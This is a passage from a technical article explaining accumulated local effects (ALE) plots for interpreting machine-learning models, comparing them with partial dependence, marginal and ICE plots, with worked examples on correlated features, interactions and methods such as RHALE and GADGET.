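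The slopes only represent where the observations are, though, which can introduce an error when bins are wide. In the example, the slope at each row is 2x₁ + x₂, and the running sum becomes 0, −1.75, −3.25, −1 and 2.5. The right end is now well above the left, mainly because the rows in the third bin are at 0.5 and 1, outside the stretch where the average effect is still falling. Comparing the predictions at the two edges covers the whole bin, wherever its rows are.

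### What the estimate converges to

Apley proves in two steps that the estimator is consistent. In the first, the bins stay fixed while the number of rows grows. By the law of large numbers, the average difference in each bin approaches the corresponding conditional expectation, so the estimated curve approaches the binned version of g. In the second, the bins become finer, and the binned version approaches g, which is defined as its limit.

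Taking both steps together requires care, because finer bins leave fewer rows in each. Heiß and colleagues summarize the condition as n growing sufficiently fast relative to K. The theorem guarantees that such a rate exists but gives no formula for it, so we can't use it to choose the number of bins for a particular dataset. It also assumes the bin edges are fixed in advance, while in practice they are quantiles of the same data.

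If f is additive in the feature, all the rows in a bin give the same difference, so the estimate of g is exact at the edges even with one row per bin. The differences vary within a bin only when the feature interacts with others, as x₁ does with x₂ in the example.

The curve converges to the ALE of the fitted model f, however good or bad that model is.

### Reading the vertical axis

Zero on the vertical axis of a centred ALE plot represents the feature's average effect over the data. In the example, the curve's height of 2.125 at x₁ = 2 means that the effect of x₁ there is that far above its average.

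Alibi's documentation gives another example, the model f = 3x₁ + 2x₂². The curve for x₁ is a straight line with slope 3 that crosses zero at about 0.45, the average of x₁. At x₁ = 0.7 its height is 0.75, which is 3 × (0.7 − 0.45).

The slope of the curve shows the direction of the effect, so a negative height does not mean that increasing the feature lowers the prediction. At x₁ = 1 in the eight-row example, the centred curve is at −0.875 but rising. The effect per unit of the feature is the local effect divided by the width of the bin. The first bin has a smaller local effect than the second (−1.75 compared with −2), but it is half as wide, so the curve is steeper there, with a slope of −3.5.

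Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, considers the changes between feature values the most important message of such plots, and points out that the overall level of an ALE curve has no meaning. The level differs between programs. Apley's plots of the bike data add the average prediction to the centred curve, so the axis shows a number of rentals. In the example, this means adding 1.875, which gives 4, 2.25, 0.25, 1 and 4, exactly x₁² at each edge. The lecture slides leave the average out, so their ALE plot of bike rentals against temperature has an axis marked from −1,000 to 500, while the axis of the partial dependence plot beside it is marked from 3,500 to 5,000.

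The height of an ALE curve is in the units of the prediction function's output. For a yes-or-no outcome, this could be a probability, but an example in the ALEPlot manual plots the log-odds. A height of 0.5 would be a very large effect in probability but a moderate one in log-odds, so the axis label needs to include the scale.

### Categories without an order

A running sum goes from one value of the feature to the next, so the values need an order. Numbers and ordered categories already have one. For example, the four weather situations in the bike data range from pleasant to bad. A yes-or-no feature has a single step, and reversing the order of its two values only changes the sign of that step. Countries, blood groups and docking stations have no natural order, so someone has to choose one.

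Once the categories have an order, the calculation is much the same as for bins. L categories have L − 1 steps between neighbours. At each step, Zhu and Apley average the change in prediction over the rows from both neighbouring categories.

In an additive model the choice of order is harmless, since the difference between two categories is the same for every row and does not depend on the route between them. With interactions the route can matter. Here are invented figures for three docking stations, with ten hours of data from each:

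| Station | Weather in its ten hours | Predicted rentals if dry | Predicted rentals if wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all dry | 100 | 60 |
| B | all wet | 100 | 60 |
| C | all dry | 120 | 40 |

In alphabetical order, the step from A to B changes no prediction. The step from B to C adds 20 for the ten dry hours from C and subtracts 20 for the ten wet hours from B, which averages to zero. The curve is flat. If A and C are neighbours, the step between them uses only dry hours, and C comes out 20 above A. Reversing an order makes no difference to the comparisons, so there are just three to consider:

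| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The heights in the table are relative to station A. The two orders that put A next to C agree about those two stations, which can be compared fairly using the data. None of the orders gives a trustworthy height for B, because comparing B with another station requires predictions for weather in which one of the two has no data.

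Apley orders the categories so that neighbours are as similar as possible in their other features, and moving a row from one category to the next rarely produces an unfamiliar combination. For each pair of categories, the program measures how much each other feature's distribution differs between them and adds up these distances. For a numerical feature, the distance can be the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For a categorical one, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) mentions tables of relative frequencies. Multidimensional scaling, which positions objects to reflect the distances between them, then turns the summed distances into an order. In the example, it would put A and C together and B at one end.

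*Package 'ale'*, Okoli's manual for a newer R package, recommends against this. The original program calculates distances from every column, including those the model does not use, so an irrelevant column can change the order. Okoli advises users to choose an order that is meaningful for interpretation, and also offers sorting by average prediction. He states that the order only affects which category comes first, second and so on. That is true of additive models, but the docking stations are a counterexample when there are interactions. Okoli's objection to irrelevant columns is fair, but removing them before calculating the distances would address it.

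Alibi's documentation says there is no consistent formulation of ALE for categorical features and therefore advises leaving them out. This seems too strict for ordered categories. For unordered ones, comparisons between similar neighbours can still be informative, but the shape of the curve is not. A turning point among unordered categories reflects only the chosen order, because putting the category with the lowest value in the middle produces a U and sorting the categories by value removes it.

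## What does ALE do differently when features are correlated?

In the eight-row example, x₁ and x₂ were uncorrelated. When features are correlated, an ALE curve can differ greatly from the two older plots that average predictions, the partial dependence (PD) plot and the marginal plot.

### Partial dependence and marginal plots

The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced the PD plot in 2001. Its height at x is the average prediction when xⱼ equals x in every row:

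PD(x) = E[f(x, X_rest)]

The average is over the marginal distribution of the other features, so the estimate uses all n rows, whatever their actual value of xⱼ:

(1/n) Σ f(x, rest_i)

A marginal plot uses only the cases whose own value of xⱼ is x:

M(x) = E[f(x, X_rest) | Xⱼ = x]

In a dataset, this means averaging over the rows with xⱼ close to x. The name "marginal plot" is confusing because the plot uses the conditional distribution of the other features, while the PD plot uses their marginal distribution. Apley notes that some software also calls PD plots "marginal plots".

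For the additive model in the invented table of bike-rental hours, the PD plot rises by 100 rentals between 10 °C and 25 °C, the amount the model adds for warmth. The marginal plot rises by 124 because it also includes the effect of the drier weather.

PD works well in that table because all four combinations of temperature and weather occur in the data. When features are strongly correlated, many combinations are missing. Grömping points out that a PD plot of height for a dataset of people at some point sets everyone's height to 193 cm, including that of six-year-olds. *TWICE* (2026), a study of wages, gives another example of such a combination, young workers with long tenure.

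Grömping considers impossible people less of a problem than plausible combinations that never occurred in the training data, for which the model may predict badly. The region that contains observations is known as the data envelope. Training penalizes errors only inside this region, so a flexible model's predictions can be almost anything outside it. Predicting there is called extrapolation. A model with a simple and correct formula may extrapolate well, but there is no reason to expect a tree to do so.

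Apley illustrates this with 200 observations along the line x₂ = x₁, with noise of standard deviation 0.05 added to both features. Observations with x₁ near 0.3 mostly have x₂ between about 0.15 and 0.45. But PD at x₁ = 0.3 averages predictions over the whole range of x₂, mostly at points far from any observation.

A marginal plot avoids this extrapolation, because it only uses rows near x₁ = 0.3. However, it mixes the effects of correlated features. If f = x₁ + x₂², then

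M(x₁) = x₁ + E[X₂² | X₁ = x₁]

In Apley's data this is roughly x₁ + x₁², so the curve for x₁ also includes the effect of x₂. The same thing happens in omitted-variable bias, where a regression leaves out a relevant variable that is correlated with an included one.

### Differences within one row

ALE uses nearby rows, as the marginal plot does, but averages changes in prediction instead of the predictions themselves. For f = x₁ + x₂², moving row i from the lower to the upper edge of its bin changes the prediction by

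(z_k + x₂ᵢ²) − (z_{k−1} + x₂ᵢ²) = z_k − z_{k−1}

Both predictions contain the same x₂ᵢ², so it cancels. Apley compares this to paired differences in experiments, where measuring the same subject before and after a treatment removes the differences between subjects.

PD has this advantage too. The change in a PD curve from one bin edge to the next is the average of f(z_k, rest_i) − f(z_{k−1}, rest_i) over all n rows. Chang and Chang (2025), in *Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models*, use this to write PD and ALE as the same running sum, except that PD uses every row for every bin, while ALE uses only the rows in that bin.

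If xⱼ is independent of the other features, the rows in a bin are a random sample of all rows, and the ALE and PD curves have the same shape apart from sampling noise. Grömping suggests approximating a PD curve with little computation by shuffling the column xⱼ, which removes its correlations with the other features, and then computing ALE.

When features are correlated, the rows a method uses determine how far it moves them. ALE moves a row by at most the width of its bin, as Chang and Chang note, whereas PD may move it across the feature's whole range.

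Both methods have a property called additive recovery. Suppose that f(x) = fⱼ(xⱼ) + r(rest), where r can be any function of the other features. Each within-row difference is then fⱼ(z_k) − fⱼ(z_{k−1}), and adding these up from the lowest edge gives

fⱼ(x) − fⱼ(x_min)

So both curves equal fⱼ up to a constant, however strongly the features are correlated. Marginal plots do not have this property.

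The condition is that the fitted model is additive in xⱼ. An additive true relationship is not enough, because a flexible model may approximate it well near the data but have a quite different shape elsewhere.

### A zero correlation without a turning point

Suppose that f = x₁ − 1.25x₂, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The covariance of x₁ with the prediction is

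Cov(x₁, f) = 1 − 1.25 × 0.8 = 0

The correlation between x₁ and the prediction is zero even though the model is linear. Each extra unit of x₁ adds 1 to the prediction, but cases with one more unit of x₁ also have on average 0.8 more units of x₂, and those 0.8 units subtract 1.

If the features are jointly normal, the average of x₂ among cases with a given x₁ is 0.8x₁. The marginal plot is then flat at zero, because x₁ − 1.25 × 0.8x₁ = 0. The PD and ALE plots are both straight lines with slope 1.

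| Plot | What it averages | Rows used at x₁ | Curve for x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | predictions | those near x₁ | flat |
| PD | predictions | all | slope 1 |
| ALE | changes in prediction | those near x₁ | slope 1 |

For example, one typical row has x₁ = −1 and x₂ = −0.8, another has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.8, and the prediction is 0 for both. Increasing x₁ by 0.1 in either row, with x₂ unchanged, raises the prediction by 0.1.

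General measures of dependence would detect a U-shaped effect, but here they miss x₁'s strong effect on the model's predictions. We can write f as −1.25(x₂ − 0.8x₁), a multiple of the part of x₂ that x₁ does not predict. When the features are jointly normal, this part is independent of x₁, so distance correlation, mutual information and Chatterjee's ξ between x₁ and f are all zero too.

A correlation near zero can therefore mean that a feature has no effect, a U-shaped or hump-shaped effect, or a steady effect that a correlated feature offsets. An ALE curve can distinguish these cases, at least in an additive model, because it would be flat in the first, curved in the second and sloping in the third.

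The offsetting case also shows that the height of an ALE curve at a given feature value is not how far the average prediction for cases with that value is from the overall average. Bodensteiner's *Comparison of ALE and PDP* uses the function f = x₁ + x₂ − x₃, where x₃ equals x₂ plus random noise. The ALE curve for x₂ has slope 1 and crosses zero at x₂ = 2, so its height at x₂ = 2.5 is 0.5. But the average prediction for cases with x₂ = 2.5 is the same as the overall average, because their x₃ is also 0.5 higher on average.

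Only the marginal plot shows the average prediction among cases with a given feature value. *TWICE* calls the average outcome among such cases a more natural target than PD, and adds ALE plots because PD can miss that average. But ALE does not estimate it either. In the example with x₁ − 1.25x₂, the average is flat while the ALE curve slopes.

### Tests where the true effects are known

Apley tested the methods on the 200 observations near the line x₂ = x₁, with the outcome x₁ + x₂². The correct curves are a straight line for x₁ and a parabola for x₂.

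For the first model, the tree with 100 leaves, the ALE curves were close to both correct curves. The marginal plots for x₁ and x₂ were close to each other because each combined the two effects. The PD curve for x₁ was much too high at small values of x₁, and the PD curve for x₂ was too low at small values of x₂.

The PD errors came from the empty corners of the scatterplot. At the point x₁ = 0.2, x₂ = 0.8, for example, the true value is 0.84. If the tree has split only on x₂ in that area, it puts this point in the same leaf as the training points near (0.8, 0.8), whose outcomes are about 1.44. PD at x₁ = 0.2 averages over many such overestimates. In the opposite corner, where x₁ is large and x₂ is small, the tree's predictions were too low, which pulled down the PD curve for x₂.

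A tree's predictions jump and cannot continue a trend, so Apley repeated the test with neural networks, which are smooth. Apley generated 50 datasets of 200 observations, this time adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the outcomes, and trained a network with ten hidden nodes on each dataset. The ALE curves were close to the truth for all 50 networks, while many of the PD curves were too inaccurate to be of much use.

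These networks fit the data well. In cross-validation, which tests a model on rows left out of its training, they explained between 96.5% and 97.5% of the variance in the outcome, close to the limit of about 97.2% that noise sets for even a perfect model. But the held-out rows come from the same narrow band as the training rows, so good test accuracy doesn't show whether the predictions in the empty corners are right, and an analyst can't rely on it to justify a PD plot.

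Apley designed these tests to show the weakness of PD, using an additive true function and very strongly correlated features. Chang and Chang provide a broader comparison, although they also use additive functions. They trained nearest-neighbour models, which predict the average outcome of the most similar training rows, on data from six functions with two to eight features. They measured how far each curve was from the true effect, averaged over 100 repetitions.

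With independent features, PD had the smaller error for all six functions, and ALE's errors were 1.2 to 3.6 times as large. At the level labeled low dependence, PD and ALE each did better on three functions. At high dependence, ALE did better on four and PD on two, though several of the differences were small. The labels understate the dependence, because the features are constructed to have correlations with the first feature of about 0.94 at the "low" level and 0.99 at the "high" one. So although ALE avoids extrapolation, it is not guaranteed to be more accurate than PD, even when the features are almost copies of each other.

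The marginal plot did worse than both in every case with dependent features, with errors up to nearly eight times those of PD, partly because it estimates a different quantity, as Chang and Chang acknowledge.

In one of the functions, x₁ + x₂² + 0·x₃, the feature x₃ has no effect. At low dependence, the PD plot showed a strong upward trend for x₃. ALE reduced this false trend, but its curves varied widely between datasets.

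### Bike rentals in hot weather

On real data, nobody knows the correct curve. Apley's bike-rental neural network had ten hidden nodes and explained about 90% of the variance in cross-validation. Its ALE curve, computed with K = 100 bins, shows predicted rentals rising to a peak at a feeling temperature of about 26 °C and then falling. The PD curve for the same network keeps rising, even past 40 °C.

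An analyst who used only the PD plot would miss the turning point. Apley attributes the difference to extrapolation. To compute PD at 40 °C, one sets the feeling temperature to 40 °C in all 17,393 hours, including winter nights, and leaves the month and the actual temperature unchanged. The network's training data contained no winter nights that felt like 40 °C. ALE uses only hours when the feeling temperature was actually close to 40 °C.

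Apley prefers the ALE curve because it agrees with common sense, which is reasonable but fairly weak evidence. Our intuition is about hot days, when the actual temperature and the feeling temperature are both high. The ALE curve shows the effect of changing the feeling temperature alone, while the network also has the actual temperature as a separate input. The effect of heat may be split between the two, and we have no strong reason to expect one feature's share to peak at the most comfortable temperature for cycling.

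The PD curve is also an accurate average of the network's predictions for the modified rows. If the network predicts many rentals for a January night that feels like 40 °C, PD describes its behavior correctly. The objection is that this behavior doesn't matter to anyone who will use the network only for ordinary weather. It would matter to someone testing how the network handles faulty sensor readings.

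### The case for partial dependence

PD is easier to explain than ALE. The height of a PD curve at 20 °C is the average prediction when the temperature is set to 20 °C for every hour in the data, which a reader can understand without learning about bins, running sums or centring.

Each point on a PD curve also averages over all n rows, while each step of an ALE curve uses only about n/K. This makes ALE more sensitive to small samples, as Heiß and colleagues confirm. Bodensteiner computed ALE curves for f = x₁x₂x₃ from 150 observations. The PD plot for x₁ clearly showed the expected straight line, but the ALE curve was so jagged that the line was hardly visible.

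PD also recovers effects that multiply. Suppose that f(x) = h(xⱼ) · r(rest), so that the other features scale the effect of xⱼ up or down. Then

PD(x) = h(x) · E[r(X_rest)]

This has the same shape as h, whatever the correlations, unless the average of r is zero. The slope of the ALE curve at x is instead

h′(x) · E[r(X_rest) | Xⱼ = x]

If the features are dependent, the second factor can change with x, which distorts the shape. For example, with f = x₁x₂, correlation bends the ALE curve, while the PD curve is flat if x₂ averages zero.

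Multiplicative effects are common enough for this to matter. In Apley's bike model, bad weather reduces rentals most at the busiest hours, and he suggests modelling the effects of hour and weather as multiplicative. If all predictions are positive, we can avoid the problem by computing ALE for log f, which turns the product into a sum, so ALE recovers log h.

Grömping (2020) makes the most detailed argument for PD, using the model

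f = 200 + x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂

where x₁ has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and x₂ has mean 50 and standard deviation 5. One more unit of x₂ changes the prediction by −0.5 + 0.1x₁, which is 0.5 for a row with an average x₁. The PD curve for x₂ is a straight line with slope 0.5 at every correlation. The slope of the ALE curve depends on which rows have which x₂:

| Correlation of x₁ and x₂ | PD slope | ALE slope at x₂ = 40 | ALE slope at x₂ = 60 |
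|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

With a correlation of 0.9, rows with a high x₂ usually have a high x₁, and x₂ has a larger effect in those rows. The ALE curve therefore gets steeper from left to right. With a correlation of −0.9, the curve for the same model gets flatter.

Grömping calls ALE plots "defective" because a plot of one feature's main effect can include part of an interaction when the features are correlated. She compares this to the way marginal plots mix effects. Apley had already argued that it is unclear whether main effects mean anything when features are dependent and interact strongly, and that nobody should interpret them without looking at the interaction. Grömping replies that one could defend marginal plots in the same way.

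Her comparison is partly right, but it goes too far. A marginal plot mixes in the effects of other features even when the model is additive, whereas ALE does so only when there are interactions. The changing slopes in the table are also real averages. At a correlation of 0.9, one more unit of x₂ raises the prediction by about 0.86 on average among rows with x₂ near 60. The PD slope of 0.5 is the average over all rows, including many for which x₂ = 60 would be very unusual. Which average is better depends on which cases the reader wants to know about, as with the effect of warmth in the invented bike data.

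*Machine Learning in Epidemiology* recommends ALE for estimating unbiased effects of correlated features. The word "unbiased" is justified for additive models, where there is one correct curve. When features interact, there are several possible targets, and "unbiased" is only meaningful if we have chosen one of them.

Grömping's argument assumes that the model predicts well everywhere, so she also tested random forests, which average the predictions of many trees. She trained two forests on 2,000 observations from her model with a correlation of −0.9, one with a single randomly chosen feature available at each split and the other with both. Each explained 95.3% of the variance in its training data. But over a grid covering the whole feature space, including the empty corners, their mean squared errors were 336 and 133, compared with 0.04 for a linear model of the correct form.

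For the worse forest, the PD curve for x₂ was almost flat, although the true slope was 0.5. The ALE curve rose at roughly the correct rate in the middle of the range but declined slightly towards the ends. Grömping still doubts that ALE curves always estimate something reasonable, and she considers the PD curve sounder in theory. But her own test supports Apley's practical point, because the PD curve failed when the model could not extrapolate.

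She recommends plotting PD with individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. An ICE curve shows the predictions for a single row as one feature changes, and the PD curve is the average of the ICE curves. Marking each row's actual feature value and prediction on the plot shows which parts of the curves are near the data.

For strongly correlated features, Grömping suggests stratified PD plots, which divide the rows into groups by the correlated feature and draw a separate PD curve for each group, over only the range of values found in that group. She did this for a forest predicting the fuel economy of 392 cars, where engine displacement and horsepower have a correlation of 0.90. Predicted miles per gallon fell steeply as displacement increased among the cars with the least horsepower, but the curve was fairly flat among those with the most. A single PD or ALE curve would have averaged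 these patterns together.

Stratifying reduces extrapolation but does not eliminate it, because the features can still be correlated within each group. It also becomes impractical when a feature is correlated with several others that do not vary together, because the groups get too small.

If only one curve is plotted for a flexible model with strongly correlated features, ALE is usually the safer choice, because its errors do not depend on predictions far from the data. PD is often better when the features are nearly independent or the sample is small. If the two curves disagree, the cause could be extrapolation or an interaction between correlated features, and ICE curves with the data points marked can help show which.

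### One feature cannot always move alone

Apley warns against reading an ALE curve as the result of moving one feature across its whole range while all the others stay fixed. For data near the line x₂ = x₁, this would mean, for example, keeping x₁ at 0.3 while varying x₂ over its full range. Most of that path is outside the data envelope, where nobody knows the outcome.

The warning applies even if the fitted model is exactly additive. The ALE curve then correctly describes what the model would predict along the path, but those predictions may be wrong, because the data can't show whether the relationship is still additive where there are no observations.

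An ALE curve adds up small changes in the prediction, each estimated from different rows. In Apley's example, the left end of the curve for x₂ comes from rows with a small x₁, and the right end from rows with a large x₁. ALE never changes a row's x₂ beyond the edges of its bin. Adding up the changes makes the overall pattern easier to see, but it isn't evidence of how the prediction for a single row would change across the full range of x₂.

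This matters most when someone plans to change one feature separately from the others. Zhu and Apley point out that a correlation in the training data may weaken later if people gain independent control over the features. The effect of each feature on its own is then more useful than the average pattern in the old data. But the new cases may also fall outside the old data envelope, and we would need some other reason to trust the model there before applying the curve to them. For example, the decline in predicted rentals above 26 °C describes small changes in feeling temperature during hours that were already hot, so we can't use it to estimate how many people would rent bikes if a January night felt like 35 °C.

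## When does an ALE curve hide a bend or show a misleading one?

Rises and falls at different values of a feature cancel in a correlation but not in an ALE curve. However, each local effect is an average over the rows in a bin, so changes can still cancel if raising the feature raises the prediction for some of those rows and lowers it for others.

Suppose the model is f = x₂ · x₁², where x₂ is +1 in half of the rows and −1 in the other half, independently of x₁. The prediction is U-shaped in x₁ when x₂ is +1 and hump-shaped when x₂ is −1. In every bin, the changes for the two groups are equal and opposite, so the ALE curve is flat even though the prediction bends for every row.

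### The product of two features

The simpler model f = x₁x₂ can produce the opposite error, where the ALE curve bends even though no single row's prediction bends as x₁ changes. Let both features be standard normal with correlation ρ. With x₂ fixed at any row's value, the prediction is a straight line in x₁ with slope x₂.

The covariance of x₁ with the prediction is E[x₁²x₂]. Reversing the signs of both features leaves their joint distribution unchanged but turns x₁²x₂ into −x₁²x₂, so the covariance is zero for every ρ.

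The PD curve is x₁ · E[X₂], which is zero everywhere. The marginal plot is x₁ · E[X₂ | X₁ = x₁], or ρx₁². For ALE, the slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which averages ρz among rows with x₁ = z. Accumulating these average slopes gives ½ρx₁² plus a constant, and centring gives Apley's result, ½ρ(x₁² − 1).

| Summary of x₁'s effect | Any ρ | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation with f | 0 | 0 | 0 |
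| PD curve | 0 | flat | flat |
| Marginal plot | ρx₁² | flat | 0.9x₁² |
| ALE curve | ½ρ(x₁² − 1) | flat | 0.45(x₁² − 1) |

When ρ = 0, increasing x₁ by one unit changes the prediction by more than 0.1 in 92% of rows, and the average absolute change is 0.8. But x₁ appears to have no effect in any of the four summaries.

The ALE curve is a U when ρ is positive and a hump when ρ is negative, with its turning point at zero. It bends because the rows at its two ends have different average values of x₂. With ρ = 0.9, rows with x₁ near −2 have an average x₂ of −1.8, so raising x₁ lowers their predictions. Rows with x₁ near 2 have an average x₂ of 1.8, so raising x₁ raises their predictions.

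For a row with x₁ = −2 and x₂ = −1.8, the prediction is 3.6. If x₁ rises to 2 and x₂ stays the same, the prediction falls steadily to −3.6. The ALE curve has the same height at −2 and 2, so anyone who read it as the path of this row's prediction would expect no overall change.

Even for small changes, the predictions for some rows move in the opposite direction to the curve. This happens whenever x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs, as they do in 14% of rows when ρ = 0.9 and 33% when ρ = 0.5.

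### Is the U informative?

Apley writes that one might argue the quadratic ALE curve in this example is "more revealing" than the flat PD curve, because the typical slope changes sign at zero. But he also calls the debate "largely academic", because he has doubts about main effects when dependent features interact strongly.

With ρ = 0.9, the U in the ALE curve correctly shows that a small increase in x₁ lowers the prediction for most rows on the left and raises it for most rows on the right. Neither the correlation nor the PD curve shows this. But the U is misleading about how the prediction for any one case changes when x₁ varies over a wide range.

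A very strong correlation creates a further difficulty. The model f = ½(x₁² + x₂²) gives every row a U-shaped response to x₁, and its ALE curve, ½(x₁² − 1), is almost the same as the product's curve at ρ = 0.9. The two models' predictions differ by ½(x₁ − x₂)², which averages 1 − ρ, or 0.1, while the product's predictions have a standard deviation of 1.35. With noisy outcomes, a training algorithm might produce something close to either model. Whether individual cases have a U-shaped response then depends mostly on predictions outside the data envelope, and no plot of the fitted model can show whether those predictions are right.

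### Second-order ALE plots

A second-order ALE plot shows two features at once, as a contour map. Apley cuts the range of each feature into bins, which divides the plane into rectangular cells. Let the edges of a cell be z₀ and z₁ for the first feature and w₀ and w₁ for the second. For each row in the cell, the method computes a difference of differences:

[f(z₁, w₁, rest) − f(z₀, w₁, rest)] − [f(z₁, w₀, rest) − f(z₀, w₀, rest)]

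Each bracket is the effect of moving the first feature across the cell, with the second feature at its upper edge w₁ or its lower edge w₀. If the two features do not interact, the brackets are equal and their difference is zero. The method averages these differences within each cell and adds up the cell averages from the lower left corner of the plane. It then subtracts the resulting surface's ALE main effects and average, which leaves only the interaction.

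For f = x₁x₂, the difference of differences equals the area of the cell in every row. After the subtractions, the surface is

x₁x₂ − ½ρ(x₁² + x₂²)

Adding back both main effects and the average prediction, which is ρ, gives exactly x₁x₂. The complete map is therefore correct at every correlation, although the one-feature curves change with ρ.

The interaction surface without the main effects is easy to misread. With ρ = 0.9, its values along the line x₂ = 0 form a hump, −0.45x₁², but the model predicts zero everywhere on that line. In Apley's bike-rental network, the interaction between hour and weather spans about −50 to +60 rentals, almost the range of the main effect of weather. Around midnight, this surface rises as the weather gets worse, but once Apley adds the main effects, worse weather lowers the predicted rentals at every hour.

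A second-order plot needs four predictions per row. With 100 bins per feature, each plot took less than a second on Apley's laptop, compared with about eight minutes for a two-feature PD plot. The main difficulty is having enough data, because K bins per feature make K² cells, and many of these are empty if the features are correlated. The number of plots also grows quickly, since 11 features form 55 pairs. An interaction among three features can still cancel out in all of these plots.

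### Individual curves

Plotting the ICE curves of individual rows is the quickest way to check for cancellation. For f = x₁x₂, the curves are straight lines through the origin, about half rising and half falling. They reveal the effect that the ALE curve hides when ρ = 0, and they show that no row's curve is U-shaped when ρ = 0.9.

In most models, ICE curves start at different heights because of the other features. Subtracting each curve's average makes their shapes easier to compare. Another option is to plot their slopes, which coincide if the feature has no interactions. ICE curves do not show which other feature is involved in an interaction, as Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio point out in *REPID* (2022). Colouring the curves by a suspected feature can help when the pattern is simple.

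ICE curves also share the extrapolation problem of PD plots. One test in *RHALE* uses a function that rises with x₁ + x₂ until the sum reaches 0.5, falls back to zero at 1 and stays there. In the data, x₂ is almost equal to x₁, so the ALE curve for x₁ peaks at about 0.25. The ICE curve for a row with x₂ = 0.1 peaks at x₁ = 0.4, a combination that hardly occurs. *RHALE* treats the ICE curves as wrong, which seems too harsh because the function is known exactly in this test and each ICE curve is accurate for its row. With a fitted model, though, nobody would know whether the peak at 0.4 was real.

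### The spread within each bin

We can also look for disagreement among the differences that ALE already calculates. *RHALE* adds a standard deviation to each bin:

s_k² = Σ (slopeᵢ − average slope)² / (n_k − 1)

The sum is over the n_k rows in bin k, and slopeᵢ is the derivative of f at row i with respect to the feature. If f is additive in the feature and the bin is narrow, the slopes are nearly equal and s_k is close to zero. A large s_k with a small average slope is a sign that positive and negative slopes are canceling in the average.

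The opening experiment in *RHALE* has 100 rows, with three independent features distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. The outcome is

Y = 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ + 10x₂ · 1{x₃ > 0} + noise

The slope for x₂ is 5 when x₃ is positive and −5 otherwise, so the true ALE curve for x₂ is flat and the true spread of the slopes is 5. With 20 bins of equal width, the estimates of the average slope and the spread were far off in many bins. For example, a bin with five slopes, each 5 or −5, can't have an average of zero. An algorithm that chooses the bin edges merged everything into a single bin and estimated an average slope close to 0 and a spread close to 5.

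The same experiment shows a weakness of using derivatives. For x₃, the method reports no effect and no spread, and *RHALE* concludes that x₃ is unrelated to the output. But moving x₃ from just below zero to just above it changes the prediction by 10x₂, up to 10 in either direction. The derivative is zero on both sides of the jump, so it misses the change. Ordinary ALE differences would include the jump in the bin that contains zero, where they would average about zero with a standard deviation of about 5.8. For trees and other models with jumps, the spread should therefore come from finite differences.

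*RHALE* also draws a shaded band around the whole curve, but the values for the separate bins are easier to trust. The band's half-width is the square root of the sum of (bin width × s_k)² over the bins up to that point. In the experiment, the half-width at the right end would be 10 with one bin but only 2.2 with 20, even if every s_k were exactly right. It shrinks because adding squares treats a row's deviations in different bins as unrelated, whereas a row with slope 5 in one bin has slope 5 in all of them.

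The direction of an effect can be clear even when the spread is large. For a neural network trained on house prices in about 15,600 California districts, the spread was large for both latitude and median income, but predicted prices fell with latitude and rose with income in almost all districts.

A small spread of slopes within a bin is weaker evidence than it seems that the ALE curve describes individual rows. In the product model, the standard deviation of the slopes at any x₁ is √(1 − ρ²), which is 1 when ρ = 0, 0.44 when ρ = 0.9 and 0.14 when ρ = 0.99. At 0.99, rows within a bin respond almost identically, but rows at the left end of the curve still respond in the opposite direction to rows at the right end. The U is just as misleading about individual rows as it is at lower correlations, but the spread barely indicates this.

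### Splitting the data into regions

If one curve mixes rows that respond differently, we can divide the rows into groups and draw a curve for each. The REPID method does this for PD plots. It first subtracts from each ICE curve that curve's average. Then it tries splitting the rows in two at every threshold on every other feature, and for each split it adds up the squared distances between the curves and their group's average curve. It keeps the split with the smallest total and repeats the search within each group. The result is a small decision tree whose leaves are regions such as "working days above 15 °C".

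*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) extends this method to ALE and to several features at once, and calls the result GADGET. For ALE, GADGET replaces the distances between ICE curves with the squared deviation of each row's difference from its bin's average. In the product model with ρ = 0, splitting at x₂ = 0 produces one region where the ALE curve rises and one where it falls, and removes 64% of the variance in the slopes. Further splits would remove more, because the slope still varies with x₂ inside each region.

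Their main test of correlated features uses the function

Y = 3x₁ + x₃ if x₃ > 0, and −3x₁ + x₃ otherwise

plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. A third feature, x₂, has no effect. Every row's response to x₁ is a straight line, but if x₁ and x₃ are strongly correlated, the overall ALE curve for x₁ is V-shaped. Splitting at x₃ = 0 recovers the two lines.

Herbinger and colleagues drew 1,000 observations at each of four correlations between x₁ and x₃, trained a neural network and a simpler additive model with the correct interaction terms, and repeated this 30 times. At correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7, GADGET always chose x₃ for the first split, whether it used ALE, PD or Shapley values. At 0.9, the neural network's results differed:

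| Method used in GADGET | First split on x₃, out of 30 | Range of the chosen thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| ALE | 30 | 0.10 |
| Shapley values | 29 | 0.15 |
| PD | 21 | 0.19 |

The network's average squared error on new data was 0.104, close to the minimum of 0.09 that the noise allows. So PD's nine wrong splits came from a model that predicted well in the region the data covered. With the simpler additive model, which extrapolates better, PD chose wrongly only once.

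This test suits the method because a single split solves the problem. In a harder test, the slope of x₁ took five different values depending on four other features. The PD version of GADGET typically found the correct five regions, while the ALE version typically found seven for boosted trees and nine for a random forest. The features in that test were independent, so ALE's main advantage did not apply.

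Splits can also reflect noise in the fitted model. To guard against this, Herbinger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the outcomes, retrain the model and measure the spread. They keep only the features whose original spread is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones. For a random forest trained on the bike data, only the hour and the working-day indicator passed. GADGET then split the data once, into working days and days off, which removed 88% of the spread for these two features. The overall ALE curve for the hour had not shown that the hour's effect has a different shape on days off.

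### Numbers that warn of interactions

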